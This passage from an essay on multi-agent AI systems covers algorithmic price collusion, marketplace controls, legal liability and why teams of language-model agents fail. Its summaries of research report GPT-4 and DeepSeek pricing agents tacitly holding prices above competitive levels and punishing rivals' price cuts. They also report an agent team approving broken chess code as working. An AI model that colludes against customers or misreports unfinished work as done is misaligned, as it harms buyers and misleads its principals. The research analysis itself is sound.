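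Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of many settings. On average, the sellers earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

To check whether prices were high only because the programs were bad at finding profitable price cuts, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the original cut unprofitable. Programs without memory, which could not respond to earlier price cuts, set almost competitive prices.

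With middling settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about 19 months if they changed their prices every minute. Calvano and colleagues accepted that such slow learning left the practical risk uncertain.

### Language models do it faster

Language models avoid much of the delay because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in nearly the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating.

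Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues tested. When the instructions repeated that profit was important, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69. A merchant could easily choose either wording without suspecting that it would affect competition.

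About one sentence in 400 in the agents' plans mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations from earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about the danger of a price war. The agent then charged more. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged an average of 1.79, so using a better model had not removed the problem.

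Calvano's result does not hold for learning programs in every market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated sellers of identical goods in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest. They tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning programs, including each against itself. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

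Language-model agents kept prices high even in this market if they set a single price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices. But prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents decided only every 25 periods, based on a summary of past results, and gave a probability for each price instead of choosing one. Bichler and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's model and instructions is not enough, because the surrounding software also affects prices.

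Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers instead in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and the "patient" ones had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
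| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One large model and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually helped customers, but a difference in model size had little effect because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The jump to 36% with three sellers is odd, since economists expect collusion to get harder as sellers join. One possible reason is that the competitive price is lower with three sellers, so the same high price is further above it.

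Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. If most sellers buy their agents from the same few companies, customers may lose the protection that differences between agents provide.

### Changing the incentives

Game theory explains why patience and information matter so much. Suppose two toner sellers each make $100 a week at a high price and $60 at the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other makes $140 until the other notices, and after that both charge the competitive price for good. If *δ* is the value today of a dollar next week, sticking to the high price pays when

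100 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 140 + 60*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. A seller who puts less weight than that on the future will undercut. If the other seller took three weeks to notice, the condition would become *δ*³ ≥ 0.5, so *δ* would have to be at least 0.79. A regulator or marketplace can therefore make collusion harder by limiting how quickly sellers see one another's prices, though customers also benefit from being able to compare prices.

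The theory gives the range of prices sellers could sustain but doesn't predict which one a particular pair of programs will reach. It is also hard to predict how a language model will interpret an instruction about the future. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents priced competitively against each other, but when Fish and colleagues told their agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price barely changed (1.685 compared with 1.689). The agents even wrote more about price wars, perhaps because the instruction prompted them to consider the future.

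AI researchers also use norms, which are rules about what agents ought to do. A system can prevent violations or penalise them afterwards. The toner marketplace could reject any order for more than twice a buyer's usual amount, or accept the order and charge a fee. Rejection is more reliable, but it would also block a buyer who had just opened a second office. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies norms to language models that compete by choosing how much to produce. It uses public "governance graphs" meant to prevent collusion.

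Norms work best against behaviour that somebody has anticipated. *Institutional AI* cites recent work on a less obvious possibility, in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. The platform might learn to put expensive products in the position agents favour, while sellers learn which phrases make agents pay more. Customers would lose money even if the platform and the sellers had no agreement.

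### Controlling the interactions

Laukyte (2013), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Multi-agent Systems*, observes that software engineers treat an agent as one part of an interacting system, while lawyers treat it either as a product or, by a legal fiction, as a person. Engineers therefore look for a remedy in the system more readily than in a single agent.

Jennings based the case for agents on interactions that nobody can foresee at design time, but warned in the same paper that the pattern and effects of these interactions are uncertain, because agents decide at run time whom to deal with. It may also be impossible to predict how the whole system will behave from a description of its parts. Jennings suggested using protocols that engineers can analyse formally, fixing the organisation in advance, or limiting how much agents interact. Each of these removes some of the flexibility that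 was the reason for using agents.

Electronic institutions are a thorough version of this approach. In the 1990s Pablo Noriega and colleagues modelled one on a Spanish fish market, where an auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer accepts. The software divides the market into scenes, such as registration, the auction and payment, and specifies which messages each role may send in each scene. Every outside agent communicates through a program called a governor, which passes on only the messages the rules allow. A buyer's agent can use any strategy, but it cannot bid before registering or leave without settling its account.

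An institution like this controls the order of interactions very well but does much less to control their combined effects. All 100 agents in the toner shortage could follow every market rule and still order 74 cartridges each, and Calvano's programs could punish a rival using only permitted price changes.

Engineers therefore also monitor systems while they run. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash worked without anyone knowing who had started the selling. Tomašev and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for markets in which agents pass tasks to one another, including waiting periods before an agent can bid for a task again and fees for reassigning tasks too often. They also warn against relying on a few underlying models, since a shared fault could make many agents fail together. The threshold for triggering a safeguard is hard to set, since a pause after every 1% fall, for example,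 would stop trading on many ordinary days.

### Foreseeability and the marketplace

The toner shortage raises the legal question of whether any of the 100 firms should have foreseen it. In negligence cases, courts generally require that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Supply-chain managers have known for decades that buyers inflate their orders during a shortage, so a firm might have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected the toner shortage. Since the 2010 flash crash, a bank whose program sells regardless of price would have the same trouble.

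Causation is harder to prove. If any one firm had ordered normally, the other 99 would have produced almost the same result, so each can truthfully argue that its agent made no difference. Strict liability would not solve this, because victims would still have to prove causation. Courts have sometimes relaxed that requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff could not identify which company had made the drug that harmed her, but the California Supreme Court allowed manufacturers to be held liable in proportion to their share of the market. Under a similar rule, each toner firm would pay 1% of the damage, but somebody would first have to find out which firms took part.

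Usually only the marketplace has that information, and it can also stop the interaction. US regulators responded to the Flash Crash mainly by giving duties to intermediaries. Brokers must have automatic controls that check orders before they reach an exchange, and exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far. EU law requires trading venues to make their members test their algorithms and to be able to halt trading. I think this is the most promising legal approach to joint effects, because nobody has to prove afterwards which agent caused them. Its main disadvantage is that it doesn't work for agents that deal with one another directly, because there is no marketplace operator to regulate.

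An operator also needs clear powers. The US exchanges had rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, whereas Quoine, the cryptocurrency exchange in the Singapore case, broke its contract when it cancelled trades made at 250 times the market rate.

Competition law is poorly suited to learned collusion, because US and EU rules against cartels require some form of agreement or coordination between firms. Two programs that separately learn to avoid price cuts have not obviously agreed on anything. Fish and colleagues point out that a careful merchant might even ask a chatbot whether it would collude and be told that it would not. Customers could then pay too much even if every merchant acted in good faith.

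Prosecutors seem unwilling to accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Authorities can also act against the conditions that make high prices easier to sustain. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, focused on information sharing. Keppo and colleagues' result for unequal data offers some support for this approach.

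### Why teams of language models fail

Agents that work for the same principal still fail often, even though they have no reason to exploit one another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven frameworks in which several language-model agents share a task such as writing software. Failure rates on the tasks examined ranged from 41% to 87%. Human experts read records of the agents' work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

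A little over 40% of the failures came from the system's design, for example when an agent failed to stop when it should have or departed from its assigned role. Roughly a third came from poor coordination. In one case, an agent had the information that the username had to be a phone number but did not pass it to the agent that was trying to log in, which kept trying without requesting it. The rest, just over a fifth, came from inadequate checking. One team of agents approved a chess program because its code ran, although the program did not enforce the rules of chess.

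Better role descriptions and an extra checking step improved results by about 15% at best. The frameworks mostly used 2024 models, so the failure rates are probably out of date. But a better model might not help if nobody gave it the information it needed.

It is harder to find which agent caused a failure than to notice that the team has failed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. People marked the agent and step responsible for each failure, and the researchers then tested whether language models could identify them. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2%.

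Later that year, West and colleagues, in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, had a model consider what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On the same records, the model found the right step 47% of the time for automatically designed systems and 29% for hand-built ones. That is a large improvement, and newer models may well do better. But a court would want stronger evidence before blaming one company's agent.

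### One order, three subagents

Some failures happen without any agent being at fault. Suppose the toner agent uses three subagents, one to count stock and two to place orders. The office needs ten cartridges, which cost $80 each from any seller.

| Time | Agent | Action | Information it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Stock agent | Reports that the office needs ten cartridges | The count in the cupboard |
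| 9:01 | First ordering agent | Sends an order to Hartley, whose website is slow | Its own order |
| 9:06 | Toner agent | Has received no reply for five minutes, so it gives the task to another subagent | The time limit has passed |
| 9:07 | Second ordering agent | Buys ten cartridges from another seller | Its own order |
| 9:08 | First ordering agent | Receives Hartley's confirmation | Its own order |

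The firm now has 20 cartridges for $1,600. That is within its $2,000 limit, so the payment check did not stop either order.

An AI researcher who reruns each agent separately will find that every choice was reasonable, given what the agent knew. Looking for the decisive error does not help much. The failure would not have happened if the first ordering agent had reported that it was still waiting, so that agent is to blame by Zhang and colleagues' definition. But nobody had asked it to report, and the toner agent could also have prevented the failure by cancelling the first order before assigning a second.

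A software engineer can reconstruct these events from the log and will probably find the design fault: the system treated the lack of a reply as a failed order. The usual fix, giving each task a unique number so that a seller ignores a repeated order, would not have worked here because the two orders went to different sellers. The engineer cannot tell from the log why Hartley's site was slow. Perhaps hundreds of other firms' agents were placing orders at 9 a.m., but those records belong to other companies.

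Legally, the firm must pay both sellers, because each received an ordinary order and had no reason to suspect a mistake. It is harder to determine who should reimburse the firm. Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility should follow the chain of contracts. If A delegates to B and B to C, A can hold B liable for C's failure, and B can recover from C. B also checks C's work and sends A a signed statement about it. In this case, both ordering agents could truthfully state that they had bought ten cartridges as requested. Neither broke its contract, so the chain leads back to the toner agent and whoever wrote its time limit.

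Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains. These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Because a program cannot pay damages, a company would have to accept the liability on its behalf. A firebreak before any repeated purchase would have prevented the second order, but it would also have interrupted the manager whenever a website was slow.

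Somebody can still read the whole log of three subagents. Jordi Weinstock, whom Farrar quotes, expects agents to distribute work among thousands of subagents, which would make it hard for anyone to reconstruct what happened. The firm should therefore decide who is responsible for the whole system before the agents start work.

### Whether unpredictability is autonomy or a defect

Nowostawski and Purvis believe that autonomy depends on unpredictability. In their example, a thermostat's behaviour is easy to predict because it largely controls the temperature it measures, while a bacterium has to deal with surroundings it does not control. They argue that a process has no autonomy for an observer who can predict everything it does, but that it makes sense to talk about choice when the observer cannot.

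This explains why a Kasbah agent could seem autonomous to a buyer who did not know its settings but automatic to its programmers. But unpredictability is not enough for autonomy. A thermostat with a loose wire is harder to predict than one that works, but it would be strange to say the fault gave it more choice. Autonomy does not require unpredictability either. A purchasing manager who always refuses bribes is predictable in that respect but still chooses to refuse them.

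Unpredictability is a defect in a closed delegation, such as a standing order for ten cartridges, but not necessarily in an open one, where the firm lets the agent choose the seller. The firm does this partly because it does not know which seller will be best on the day. If the agent had to be completely predictable, the firm would have to choose the seller in advance.

Only some facts about agents' behaviour need to be predictable. In the prime-number system, anyone can predict that 10 will be removed, though not which agent will remove it. Similarly, the firm needs to know that its agent will not spend more than $2,000, but not which seller the agent will choose.

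A predictable result may also be a bad one. Calvano's programs took different routes and settled on different prices, but their average profits were consistently far above the competitive level. A regulator who knows this can predict the high prices quite well but still has to find a way to lower them.
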